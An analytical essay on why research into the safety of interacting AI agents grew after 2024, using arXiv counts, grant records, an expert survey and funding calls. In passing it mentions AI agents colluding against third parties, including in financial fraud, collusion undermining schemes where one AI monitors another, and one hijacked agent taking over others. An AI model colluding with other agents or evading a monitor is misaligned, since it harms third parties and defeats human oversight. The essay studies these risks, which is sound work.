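# Why research on the safety of interacting AI agents grew after 2024: funders' advice, commercial agents or new labels

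## What is being explained, and what would count as an explanation

Multi-agent safety research aims to understand or reduce the harms that arise when AI agents interact, beyond the faults of any single agent. Published work on it has grown quickly since 2024. Over the same period, funders began to ask for such work, companies began selling AI agents, and researchers from an older field of machine learning turned to the language models those agents run on. Nobody appears to have published a causal study of how much each of these developments contributed to the growth, so the evidence is indirect and consists mostly of dates, sums of money and the content of the papers.

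### Agents and principals

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is such a model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, gives an example in which a user tells the agent to make the bank transfer described in an email to Alice. A control program, called the harness, passes this instruction to the model, which responds with a call to a tool, such as a search of the mailbox. The harness runs the search and returns the result, the model produces the next call, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as complete. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop of planning, acting and observing as the test of whether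 a system is an agent. By this test, a system that gives a single answer to a single prompt is not an agent, while personal assistants such as Google's Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw are, as are the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In the bank transfer, that is the user. With several agents, it matters a good deal whether they all have the same principal.

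In a single-principal system, one person or organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot passes the request, in plain prose, to the company's booking agent. The request doesn't specify a departure city or seat class, so the booking agent uses the details of its usual traveller, an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The company can fix this alone, for instance by making its agents exchange a form that blocks the booking if a field is empty. Such systems can be much larger. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figure of up to 300 sub-agents working on one job under its Kimi K2.6 model.

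In a multi-principal system, agents of different principals meet. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a homely example. Sixty-nine employees of the company told an agent what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then haggled among themselves, with no human stepping in, over a snowboard, ping-pong balls and several hundred other things. They struck 186 deals. In parallel runs Anthropic gave some people a weaker model without telling them. One folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did, and people with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. Anthropic built every agent in this market, but the agents still had different principals, because each bargained for a different person. (*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a 2026 paper, uses "multiple principal" for one agent that serves several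 users at once, which is another problem.)

Most systems in use today have a single principal, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for research proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, observes. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups, found that firms rarely connect even their own agents by design. A company whose agents book the wrong flights loses money until it fixes them, so it has a reason to pay for the research. When a failure arises between two companies' agents, there may be no one responsible for fixing it. The Foundation bases its case for funding on this difference. It expects market forces to deal with some problems and leave others neglected, which is funders' term for problems that would receive little work without extra support. The Foundation is arguing for its own programme, and its claim is a forecast. But if the forecast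 is right, funders' influence is most likely to show in research on multi-principal problems.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single agent. It sorts the rest by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 on the American rule for letting an emergency vehicle pass, pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Each rule was good on its own, but the two were incompatible. When the two copies drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

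Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly different goals reach one outcome when another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. Their low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone had one, the restaurants would be fully booked while many of their tables stayed empty.

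Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants and that usually harms a third party. German petrol stations widely adopted price-setting software in 2017, and economists later found that where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted towards collusion, at drivers' expense. These programs were far simpler than LLM agents.

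The kind of failure corresponds roughly to the number of principals. Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to share exactly the same goal when one principal deploys them all, so miscoordination is mostly a problem for single-principal teams. Conflict requires agents with different interests, and collusion usually involves them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. If so, the problems that companies have most reason to fix are also the ones most likely to shrink on their own.

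### The older field

Researchers studied interacting agents long before LLMs existed. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several such learners into one environment. In a common exercise, three robots collect apples on a grid, and some apples are too heavy for one robot to lift alone. At every step each robot picks one of six actions, the three choices together change the grid, and each robot receives an observation and a reward. If all three share every reward, they only have to learn to work together. If only the robots that lift an apple are rewarded, each has a reason to race the others to the light apples while still needing their help with the heavy ones. Because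 all three are learning at once, a habit that earned one robot rewards early on may stop working when the others change their habits.

*FlexMARL* (2026), a paper on the engineering of training, sharply distinguishes LLM agents from older multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The older work mostly kept to well-structured environments with a fixed set of actions, whereas LLM agents take in unstructured information and act by producing text. Zhang sees both a break from the older work and continuity with it. He extends its mathematics so that agents can create and remove other agents during a task, yet he describes recent papers on training LLM teams as cooperative MARL with new units that can be assigned credit.

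The overlap extends to safety research. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which LLMs had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues compare this result with MARL work from 2017 on the same sort of dilemma. The benchmark could be called new because nobody knew how LLMs would behave, or old because the dilemma had already been studied. Much of the disagreement over the growth of multi-agent safety is about how to classify individual papers in this way.

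### What attribution means

Attributing growth to a cause means estimating how much smaller or different the growth would have been without it. (Reid and colleagues use the same word in a different sense, for working out which agent caused a failure.) Let N1 be the number of papers that appear when a funding call exists, and N0 the number that would have appeared without the call. The call's effect on the number of papers is N1 − N0. Researchers can count N1 but cannot observe N0, and arguments about a funder's influence are mostly arguments about N0. An acknowledgement of a funder at the end of a paper shows that the authors received money, but they might have written the same paper with other money, or a different paper on the same subject.

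A cause can change how many papers are written and which problems they address. It can also change their timing, by bringing forward work that would have come later. Any of these effects can occur without the others, as an invented case shows.

Suppose twenty laboratories work on multi-agent safety, and each writes two papers a year, which is all its staff can manage. Most of these papers are about miscoordination. A funder then offers grants only for work on conflict and collusion. Five laboratories win grants, drop their ten planned papers on miscoordination, and write four on conflict and six on collusion instead.

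| Subject of paper | Without the call | With the call |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 30 | 20 |
| Conflict | 6 | 10 |
| Collusion | 4 | 10 |
| All papers | 40 | 40 |

The funder's call added no papers overall, but it doubled the number on conflict and collusion, from ten to twenty. An analyst who compares only the totals will wrongly conclude that the call had no effect. Another, who counts acknowledgements, will find the funder named in ten of the forty papers and may wrongly credit it with a quarter of the field.

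Suppose also that shops were going to hand their pricing to LLM agents two years after the call, and that the same five laboratories would have switched subjects then without any grant. The call would then have started the work two years earlier without lastingly changing what the laboratories study. The value of that head start depends on when the harm arrives. The result would also differ if the grants paid for new staff. The laboratories could then keep their old projects, and the total amount of research would rise once the new people were hired and trained.

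### The rival explanations

Four explanations are in play, and each takes a sentence to state.

- Guidance: funders and advisers, through funding calls, research agendas and reports such as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, drew researchers to problems they would otherwise have left alone.
- Commercial products: the spread of LLM agents gave researchers real failures to study, ready-made systems to study them on, and companies that wanted answers.
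- Academic fashion: researchers crowd into whatever subject is bringing others citations and jobs, and agents became that subject.
- Relabelling: researchers present work they would have done anyway as safety research, with little change to its question or method.

Unlike the other two explanations, relabelling reduces the growth to be explained. To the extent that it is true, the apparent growth came from wider use of the label rather than more research.

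Each explanation should produce a different pattern of research. If funders' guidance mattered, growth should follow the funding calls and research agendas by the time it takes to do the research, and should be strongest on the multi-principal problems that companies have little reason to fund. If commercial products drove the growth, work should increase first on the single-principal teams already in use. If fashion was the only cause, research on multi-agent safety should grow about as fast as other research on LLM agents. If existing kinds of work were relabelled, the relabelled papers should differ from those published before 2024 mainly in vocabulary.

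The evidence for each cause will be hard to separate, because the causes affect one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites the growing deployment of agents as a reason for its funding call, so commercial products helped prompt the funder's advice. The call also lists three earlier papers as its inspiration, including the Foundation's own report, so research influenced the advice too. Google DeepMind is a partner in the call, and Google sells an agent. A new fund can also make a subject fashionable and give a researcher in multi-agent reinforcement learning a reason to put "safety" in a title.

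The shares of credit also don't have to add up to 100%. If a paper needed both a commercial agent to test and a grant to pay for the testing, removing either would have prevented it, so each gets full credit when judged by what would have happened without it. If a laboratory had a grant for the subject and a company willing to pay for the same study, the paper would have appeared without either one, so neither gets credit, even though the paper would be very unlikely to have appeared with neither. A strong case that commercial agents contributed to the growth is therefore not, by itself, evidence that funders' advice did little.

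## How much the research has grown

Nobody appears to keep a running count of papers on multi-agent safety. The closest long-running record comes from arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers post their papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Its cs.MA category covers all kinds of research on multiagent systems, from robot swarms and traffic models to teams of LLM agents. The category's monthly listing has 92 entries for October 2020 (*Multiagent Systems*, 2020) and 274 for October 2025 (*Multiagent Systems*, 2025), about three times as many.

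Most of those 274 papers have nothing to do with safety, but the totals indicate how fast research on interacting agents has grown as a whole. If safety papers had kept the same share of that research, their number would have grown at the same rate, and their growth would need no separate explanation.

### Entries in cs.MA, month by month

The table compares each month with the same month in other years because the totals follow the academic calendar. In 2021 the category had 75 entries in September, 91 in October and 73 in November, and in 2025 October again had more than September or November. The table identifies the monthly pages by date because they all have the same title.

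| Month | Up to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 86 in 2023 | – | 140 | – |
| March | 90 in 2020 | 127 | 188 | 1.5 |
| June | 102 in 2021 | – | 181 | – |
| July | – | – | 201 | – |
| September | 90 in 2019, 75 in 2021 | 113 | 213 | 1.9 |
| October | 92 in 2020, 91 in 2021 | – | 274 | – |
| November | 73 in 2021 | 121 | 243 | 2.0 |
| December | 78 in 2022, 102 in 2023 | 104 | 210 or more | 2.0 |

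The category barely grew from 2019 to 2023. March 2024 had about 40% more entries than March 2020, but December 2024 had only two more than December 2023. Nearly all of the rise came in 2025. There were 140 entries in January and 188 in March, and by the autumn each month had about twice as many as a year earlier. Whatever caused the rise was therefore already having an effect in the first months of 2025.

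The total rose 2.1-fold from December 2023 to December 2025. Comparing December 2023 with October 2025 would exaggerate the growth, giving a 2.7-fold rise, because they are different months of the year.

arXiv adds papers to a month's page as they arrive, so a copy saved too early gives a false total. A copy of the August 2024 page has 11 entries and a copy of the March 2026 page has 26, because both date from the first days of the month. The January 2026 copy has 104, but it stops in the middle of the month. (Half of January 2026 had thus already outdone the whole of January 2023.) The December 2025 copy may also predate the last additions, which is why the table treats 210 as a minimum. Once a month is over, its total hardly moves: a second copy of the November 2024 page has 120 entries where the first has 121.

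Looser tagging cannot be the main cause of the rise, because the number of papers with cs.MA as their main category also grew. Every paper on arXiv has one main category, and its authors may add others. The cs.MA totals include cross-lists, such as a robotics paper that also carries the cs.MA tag. If authors had only become freer with the tag, the totals would have risen while the number of papers with cs.MA as their main category stayed the same. That number was 15 in September 2021, 22 in December 2022, 30 in December 2023, 41 in March 2024 and at least 50 in December 2025, a rise of at least two-thirds from December 2023 to December 2025.

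### Correcting for arXiv's own growth

arXiv as a whole has been growing as well. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, an announcement of October 2026, the server's staff put submissions in September 2026 at 40,363, roughly double the monthly figure of two years earlier. A category that did no more than keep pace would have doubled over those two years.

The cs.MA counts that extend furthest into 2026 come from another arXiv page, which covers only the last five days on which the server announced new papers. The page had 31 entries on 24 April 2024, 62 on 14 November 2025 and 115 on 3 June 2026. Five days is a short sample, but the first two counts fit the monthly totals well. With about 21 announcement days in a month, 31 entries in five days equals about 130 a month, close to the 127 of March 2024, and 62 equals about 260, against 243 for November 2025. By the same calculation,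 115 entries would mean about 480 a month.

The correction divides the growth of the category by the growth of the server:

- Growth of cs.MA over 25 months: 115 / 31 = 3.7
- Growth of arXiv over 25 months, if it doubles every 24: 2^(25/24) = 2.06
- Growth of cs.MA's share of arXiv: 3.7 / 2.06 = 1.8

If cs.MA had grown only as fast as arXiv overall, the 31 entries would have become about 64. The other 51 are growth beyond that.

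The 1.8 figure is rough because small counts vary by chance. If papers arrived independently, the 95% range for the 3.7-fold rise would be 2.5 to 5.5, and the category's share of arXiv would have grown by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.7. The true range is wider because many papers arrive in bunches around deadlines.

The monthly totals are larger and steadier, but they stop at the end of 2025. September, November and December together had 338 entries in 2024 and 666 in 2025, or 1.97 times as many. If arXiv grew at an even rate over the two years in which it doubled, it grew 1.41-fold in each, and cs.MA's share became about 1.4 times as large in the first. The share rose by more than that if most of arXiv's growth came in the second year, and barely rose if nearly all of it came in the first. A cs.MA total for September 2026 would remove the need for these assumptions, because it would cover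 the same two years as arXiv's own comparison. cs.MA had 113 entries in September 2024, so a total above about 226 would mean that it had grown faster than arXiv. The September 2025 total was already 213.

The growth that remains after dividing by the growth of arXiv as a whole may not all belong to multiagent systems. arXiv also covers physics and mathematics, so if computer science grew faster than the other fields, part of the remaining growth reflects computer science in general. Dividing by arXiv's growth also cannot separate interest in interacting agents from interest in agents generally. The most informative baseline would therefore be research on LLM agents, which an index such as OpenAlex can approximate by counting works on "agentic AI".

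### Conference deadlines

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and they tend to post a paper when they submit it or when they hear that a conference has accepted it. Of the first 50 papers on the October 2025 page, 13 have a note or reference naming a conference or workshop. Two were submissions to the 2026 American Control Conference, and others had been accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, or at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents. The mix was different a month later, when five of the first 50 entries for the five days to 14 November 2025 were papers for the 2026 conference of AAAI, an artificial-intelligence society.

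Conference deadlines can badly distort a comparison of five-day counts taken in different seasons. The April 2024 window came before the usual May deadline for NeurIPS, and the June 2026 window came after it. June may well be a busy month for this category, which had 102 entries in June 2021 and 75 that September. The size of the effect in 2026 is unknown, but October 2025, a busy month, had about 30% more entries than either September or December. If the season raised the June 2026 count by the same 30%, a normal week would have had 88 entries instead of 115, the rise since April 2024 would be 2.9-fold, and the growth in cs.MA's share of arXiv would drop from 1.8-fold to 1.4-fold, the same as the growth calculated from monthly totals for the single year to late 2025.

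Comparing the same month in different years removes most of the problem, but moving a deadline from late September to early October would still shift a batch of papers and distort both months' counts. Adding neighbouring months together helps. September, October and November had 239 entries in 2021 and 730 in 2025, a 3.1-fold rise that moving a deadline by a week or two would barely change. New conferences and workshops are harder to allow for. A workshop on LLM agents that did not exist in 2021 gives people a reason to write a short paper by a certain date, and that paper counts as one entry, the same as a full study.

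### Thin papers and the submission cap

In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three active submissions at once. In its announcement, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said its moderators had been seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that total submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*).

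All the cs.MA counts above predate the cap, so it cannot have affected them. It could affect counts from October 2026 onwards, because a group that used to post five papers a month through one member may now spread them among several, hold some back, or combine two into one. A fall in the category's count would not necessarily mean less research, so anyone extending the series will have to treat October 2026 as a break in it.

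The thin papers that the moderators remarked on could inflate the earlier counts. If AI tools make it easy to turn one piece of work into three papers, the number of papers can triple while the amount of research stays the same. Dividing by arXiv's growth corrects for this only if thin papers are about as common in cs.MA as elsewhere. They may be more common in cs.MA, because people who build LLM agents for a living are presumably quick to use them for writing, and a new arrangement of agents for a new task (diagnosing a disease, drafting a chart, pricing a trade) suits a short paper. Nobody seems to have measured whether they are. The totals also include an October 2025 paper that was withdrawn over a fundamental error in its method.

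arXiv had earlier become stricter about review articles and position papers in computer science, after a flood of AI-generated ones. Officially it had never accepted either type, the news site The Decoder reported, but moderators used to let them through at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt from the stricter practice. This could matter more for safety than for the category as a whole, because young fields produce many surveys, taxonomies and calls to action. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, with its classification of failures, is partly a work of this kind. A survey that a moderator turns away disappears from the count even if it circulates widely by other routes.

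### Counting the safety papers

In one week of November 2025, cs.MA, arXiv's category for multiagent systems, included papers on the link between malaria and diabetes, the electric signals of fish, and ways to stop long lorries from jackknifing. It also included *When AI Agents Collude Online*, on LLM agents that cooperate in financial fraud. A count of all cs.MA papers therefore measures the growth of multi-agent methods more than the growth of concern about safety.

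Paper titles give a rough count of safety research. The December 2023 page has 30 papers with cs.MA as their main category, mostly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, traffic, control theory or simulation. None has a title plainly about harm from interactions among AI agents, though a looser count might include two: a review of work on cooperation and a paper on defending learning agents against corrupted messages. Among the first 50 such papers of December 2025, two titles plainly fit: *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, a taxonomy of risks when one LLM interacts with another. A looser count could add six more, on trust between agents, governance, privacy, resilience and deception in a party game.

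| December page, papers with cs.MA as main category | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles examined | 30 (all) | 50 (the first 50) |
| Plainly about harm from interacting AI agents | 0 | 2 |
| Arguably about it | 2 | 6 |

On the generous count, safety papers rose from 2 of 30 titles (about 7%) to 8 of 50 (16%), which suggests that safety grew faster than the rest of the category. With numbers this small, though, two or three doubtful titles could reverse the result. A title is also weak evidence of what a paper contains, and it is the easiest part to relabel.

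The category also misses relevant work. arXiv has a separate cryptography and security category, and a paper on how one hijacked agent can take over others fits there at least as well as in cs.MA. Such a paper appears on the cs.MA page only if it also has the cs.MA tag. Of the first 50 entries for the five days to 14 November 2025, only one came from the security category, and it was about running an organisation on a blockchain. If many security researchers took up interacting agents during 2025, the cs.MA totals would hardly reflect it. Multi-agent safety research could therefore have grown faster or slower than cs.MA.

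A count by people who sort papers by subject avoids some of these problems. The third edition of an annual review of technical AI safety, published in 2025, organises about 800 links by research programme. It groups programmes with a total of 62 outputs under the heading "multi-agent first", but several of them concern whose values an AI system should follow, or how it should fit into human institutions. Two of the programmes deal directly with several AI systems at once, one with theory and the other with tools for designing and testing. Each has 12 outputs, and together they make up about 3% of the review's links. Sparse coding, a single technique for reading a model's internal workings, has 44 outputs in the same review.

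By the end of 2025, after the fastest year of growth in cs.MA, people who follow AI safety closely still considered multi-agent work a small part of the field. A single edition of the review cannot show how fast that work grew. Comparing editions would require the same headings and equal search effort each year, since a more thorough search finds more work. The figure of 24 is also not a full count, because the review lists only "some outputs" under each heading and its compilers spent about two hours on each entry.

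The review leaves out misuse, policy, product standards and automated cybersecurity, which excludes much of the work that companies selling agents would be likely to pay for. A tally from the review will therefore overrepresent research that philanthropic funders support and underrepresent research that commercial products prompted. A researcher whose organisation appears in another part of the review also found that all three papers listed there had made-up titles, apparently written by a language model, although the links led to real pages. The review is meant to help newcomers choose what to work on, so if it succeeds, the next edition will count some papers that the previous one helped bring about.

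## The case that funders and published advice led the growth

The case that funders and published advice led the growth rests on the order of events. A small charity began paying for research on cooperation among AI agents in 2021, before companies were selling LLM agents. In 2024 a think tank told funders that it had found no papers on the safety of interacting agents from three leading AI companies, and that the companies had little reason to write any. In 2025 the charity published a catalogue of the risks, and experts in a survey rated the subject both important and fairly cheap to advance. Larger amounts of funding followed. On this view, without the funding and advice, researchers would have taken up the subject later and spent more of their time on failures that companies already wanted fixed.

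Most of the sequence is easy to document, but it is much harder to show the last step, that the advice and money led to papers nobody would otherwise have written.

### An early funder

The grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. The first two grants on the foundation's list date from 2021. One gave Vincent Conitzer $500,000 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the game theory and decision theory of cooperating machines. The other gave Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford £166,370, which paid for its first postdoctoral researcher. Grants that pay for new staff are the most likely to increase the total amount of research.

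By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants, worth about $3.1 million in all. The early ones mostly concerned game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, such as ways for one learning program to steer another towards cooperation. The first grant for work on LLMs, worth $450,000, began in 2023 and was for tests of how well the models negotiate, deceive and reason about others. A later grant of $293,574 supports work that includes GovSim, the benchmark in which LLMs had to share a fishing lake. Some of the money falls outside multi-agent safety as defined here, including $233,264 for a project on how a single AI system should weigh the wishes of many people.

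When the Cooperative AI Foundation chooses projects, it asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It is asking about N0, the number of papers that would appear without the funder, before it awards any money. The Foundation points out that several academic groups often knowingly race towards the same result, and it sees less reason to fund a result that others will reach anyway. It gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would be unlikely without its support.

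A funder that is good at spotting neglected projects will change more with each grant than one that backs whatever is popular. But it is hard to check afterwards whether a project would have been neglected without the grant, and here the recipients were already close to the subject. Conitzer and Foerster are among the Foundation's advisers, as is Natasha Jaques, who shared the $450,000 grant on LLMs. They might well have studied interacting agents without the funding, probably with fewer staff.

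By 2024 the Foundation (CAIF) was funding people as well as projects. It awarded £657,000 in new grants that year, according to *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* by Tilli (2025), who helps run its grants. It also chose its first 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants, held a summer school and a retreat for senior researchers, and put a course on cooperative AI online.

### What the AI companies were publishing

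Funders who want to avoid paying for work that companies will do themselves need to know what the companies are doing. Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to provide this information in September 2024. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each under the one heading that fitted best. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about reading a model's internal workings, and none were about multi-agent safety.

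The zero should be interpreted with caution. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' own websites and arXiv, where they looked for safety terms in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They missed Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of test environments for cooperation and related behaviour among agents, partly because the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no such term. Google DeepMind also had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent", which did not describe its work in terms of safety. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged all this and wrote that their data understated what the companies were doing.

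The search missed papers on other subjects too. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's post about the analysis, *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy estimated that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work in the period. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. Stein-Perlman called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality.

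So the zero is good evidence that the three companies rarely presented work as multi-agent safety, but weaker evidence that they weren't doing any. This matters for the growth after 2024, because if a company that already studied interacting agents began to put "safety" in its titles, a count made by the same method would rise even if the company did little new research.

The advice to funders depended more on the companies' incentives than on the count. Delaney and colleagues considered three of them:

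- Reputation. When one company's system causes harm, everyone knows whom to blame. When the harm comes from several companies' systems acting on one another, they may not, so no company gains much by preventing it.
- Regulation. The same uncertainty makes it hard to write effective rules, and without rules companies have less need to do research in order to comply. Competitors might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.
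- Usefulness. Here the incentive favours research, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that the companies had published little on multi-agent safety and would not become much more motivated to work on it. They concluded the same about building deliberately misaligned models to study and about designing AI systems on safer principles from the start. They wrote that progress on all three might be slow unless governments, charities or universities funded the work or did it themselves. Their closing discussion was less definite about multi-agent safety, which they expected to become more relevant to companies that build agents, although they thought some of the obstacles might remain.

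The missing Google DeepMind papers weaken the count more than the forecast, which was based on incentives. But the judgements about those incentives were fairly loose. The analysis also found no papers on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The authors saw little benefit to companies from control research in reputation, regulation or usefulness, but expected companies to adopt control if outsiders showed that it worked. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control was not also on the list of neglected subjects, and the stated incentives alone don't readily explain the omission.

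Delaney and colleagues also warned funders against using the analysis on its own to pick projects. A subject can be neglected because it is unpromising, and they had not tried to judge which subjects were likely to produce useful results.

### The risk report and the expert survey

Two publications in 2025 addressed that question. The first, the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, came out in February. It drew on existing studies, small new experiments and argument, and gave researchers, funders and policymakers a list of failures to work on.

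The report's influence could have begun before its publication. Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, gave a presentation with the same title at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. Delaney and colleagues cited that presentation when they defined multi-agent safety, and took two of their points from it. One was that collusion could undermine safety schemes in which one AI system watches another. The other was the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars.

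The second publication, also from IAPS, appeared in May. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 of the 515 researchers invited rated areas of technical work on the reliability and security of AI. The organisers divided the work into 105 areas and asked respondents to rate only those they knew, scoring importance and tractability from 1 to 5. A high importance score meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The product of the two averages was the area's "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

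Only 76 areas had at least three ratings on both scales. All six areas in the multi-agent interactions category ranked in the top 18. The table also includes two related areas from a separate category on cooperation and mechanism design (the study of rules that give self-interested agents reason to behave well).

| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Promise | Importance | Tractability | Raters (importance, tractability) |
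|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and tests for groups of agents | 7 | 18.35 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7, 7 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 8 | 18.29 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 7, 6 |
| Safety and emergent abilities | 11 | 17.63 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7, 7 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 16 | 17.00 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5, 4 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 17 | 16.83 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 7, 5 |
| Network effects and instability | 18 | 16.61 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6, 6 |
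| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 11.25 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4, 4 |
| Mechanism design and communication | 64 | 9.80 | 2.80 | 3.50 | 5, 4 |

With so few raters, the exact ranks mean little. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent metrics had given a 3 instead of a 5, the average would have dropped from 4.43 to 4.14 and the area would have fallen from 7th place to 14th. The consistency across the category's six areas is more persuasive than any one rank, although mostly the same few people probably rated all six.

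O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so those who rated multi-agent security probably work on it. The survey was anonymous, and its organisers could not check whether respondents favoured their own subjects. Specialists did not always do so. The three who rated the importance of "double descent", a puzzle in the theory of deep learning, gave it an average of 2. Self-promotion also does not easily explain the low scores for mechanism design.

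Based on the results, O'Brien and colleagues advised funders and policymakers to pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years, together with tools for overseeing AI and independent tests of dangerous capabilities. A multi-agent testbed is a controlled environment where researchers can watch agents interact. They recommended all three at the smaller of two spending levels, under $10 million.

The advisers' recommendations were connected. Usman Anwar, a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation, was lead author on a 2024 review of safety problems in LLMs. Delaney and colleagues cited that review for their account of multi-agent safety. O'Brien and colleagues took the first version of their list of research areas largely from it and thanked Anwar for his help. The three documents' shared recommendation of the subject is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than three independent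 recommendations would be. But the overlap supports the claim that guidance had influence, since it suggests that a few people connected with one small funder affected what other advisers told much larger funders.

### Larger sums

The biggest commitment came from the British government. Scaling Trust, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. As of October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a first group of teams, and further grants are due every quarter. Tariq Elahi at the University of Edinburgh is building a tool for reasoning about the security of new multi-agent protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages. Another team is working on designing such protocols automatically.

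Not all of the £50 million is for multi-agent safety. ARIA also funds a team that will share data from automated manufacturing and another that embeds watermarks in the movements of robots. One of its theory projects is on models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. Such a proof could help an agent decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent, but it would be just as useful to a person using a single model.

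The joint call of June 2026 fits the definition more closely. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, runs it with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, and with support from Google's charitable arm. In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the partners ask for work on large populations of agents that belong to different principals. They name four clusters of problems:

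- Testbeds, in which populations of frontier models can interact for long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints.
- The science of agent networks, including how abilities that no single agent has can emerge in a group.
- Agent infrastructure, such as systems for checking an agent's identity, reputation and commitments.
- Oversight and control, including methods to detect collusion and to trace a failure back to the agents that caused it.

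Schmidt Sciences and its partners expect the market to neglect security in the infrastructure that agents use. Companies are quickly adopting protocols for agents to communicate, such as A2A, and protocol designers tend to put usefulness before security. Each new user makes a protocol more valuable to the others, so a widely adopted one is hard to replace even if it is unsafe. The partners therefore prefer to stress-test and strengthen the protocols already in use rather than invent rivals. This is a more specific argument for outside funding than the claim that nobody is responsible for failures between companies.

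The partners put testbeds first, because without realistic and repeatable environments researchers can't compare methods in the other three clusters. Thirteen months earlier, a survey by O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds. The survey may have influenced the partners, but they name three other papers as their inspiration: the Foundation's risk report, ARIA's case for Scaling Trust, and Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, on the possibility that very capable AI will emerge as a network of more limited systems. Multi-agent testbeds also predate the survey. Google DeepMind published the first version of Melting Pot in 2021, and the Cooperative AI Foundation paid for a contest based on it in 2023.

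The call is small compared with the funding the survey considered. Respondents judged what $10 million would do for one research area, and funding six multi-agent areas at that level would cost $60 million. The partners have up to $10 million in total. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, to cover one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for 33 projects at $300,000 each or ten at $1 million each.

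Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the partners expected to tell applicants the results in the autumn. No list of winners appears to have come out by early December. The grants therefore cannot have paid for any of the growth by then, although some researchers may have started work while preparing a proposal.

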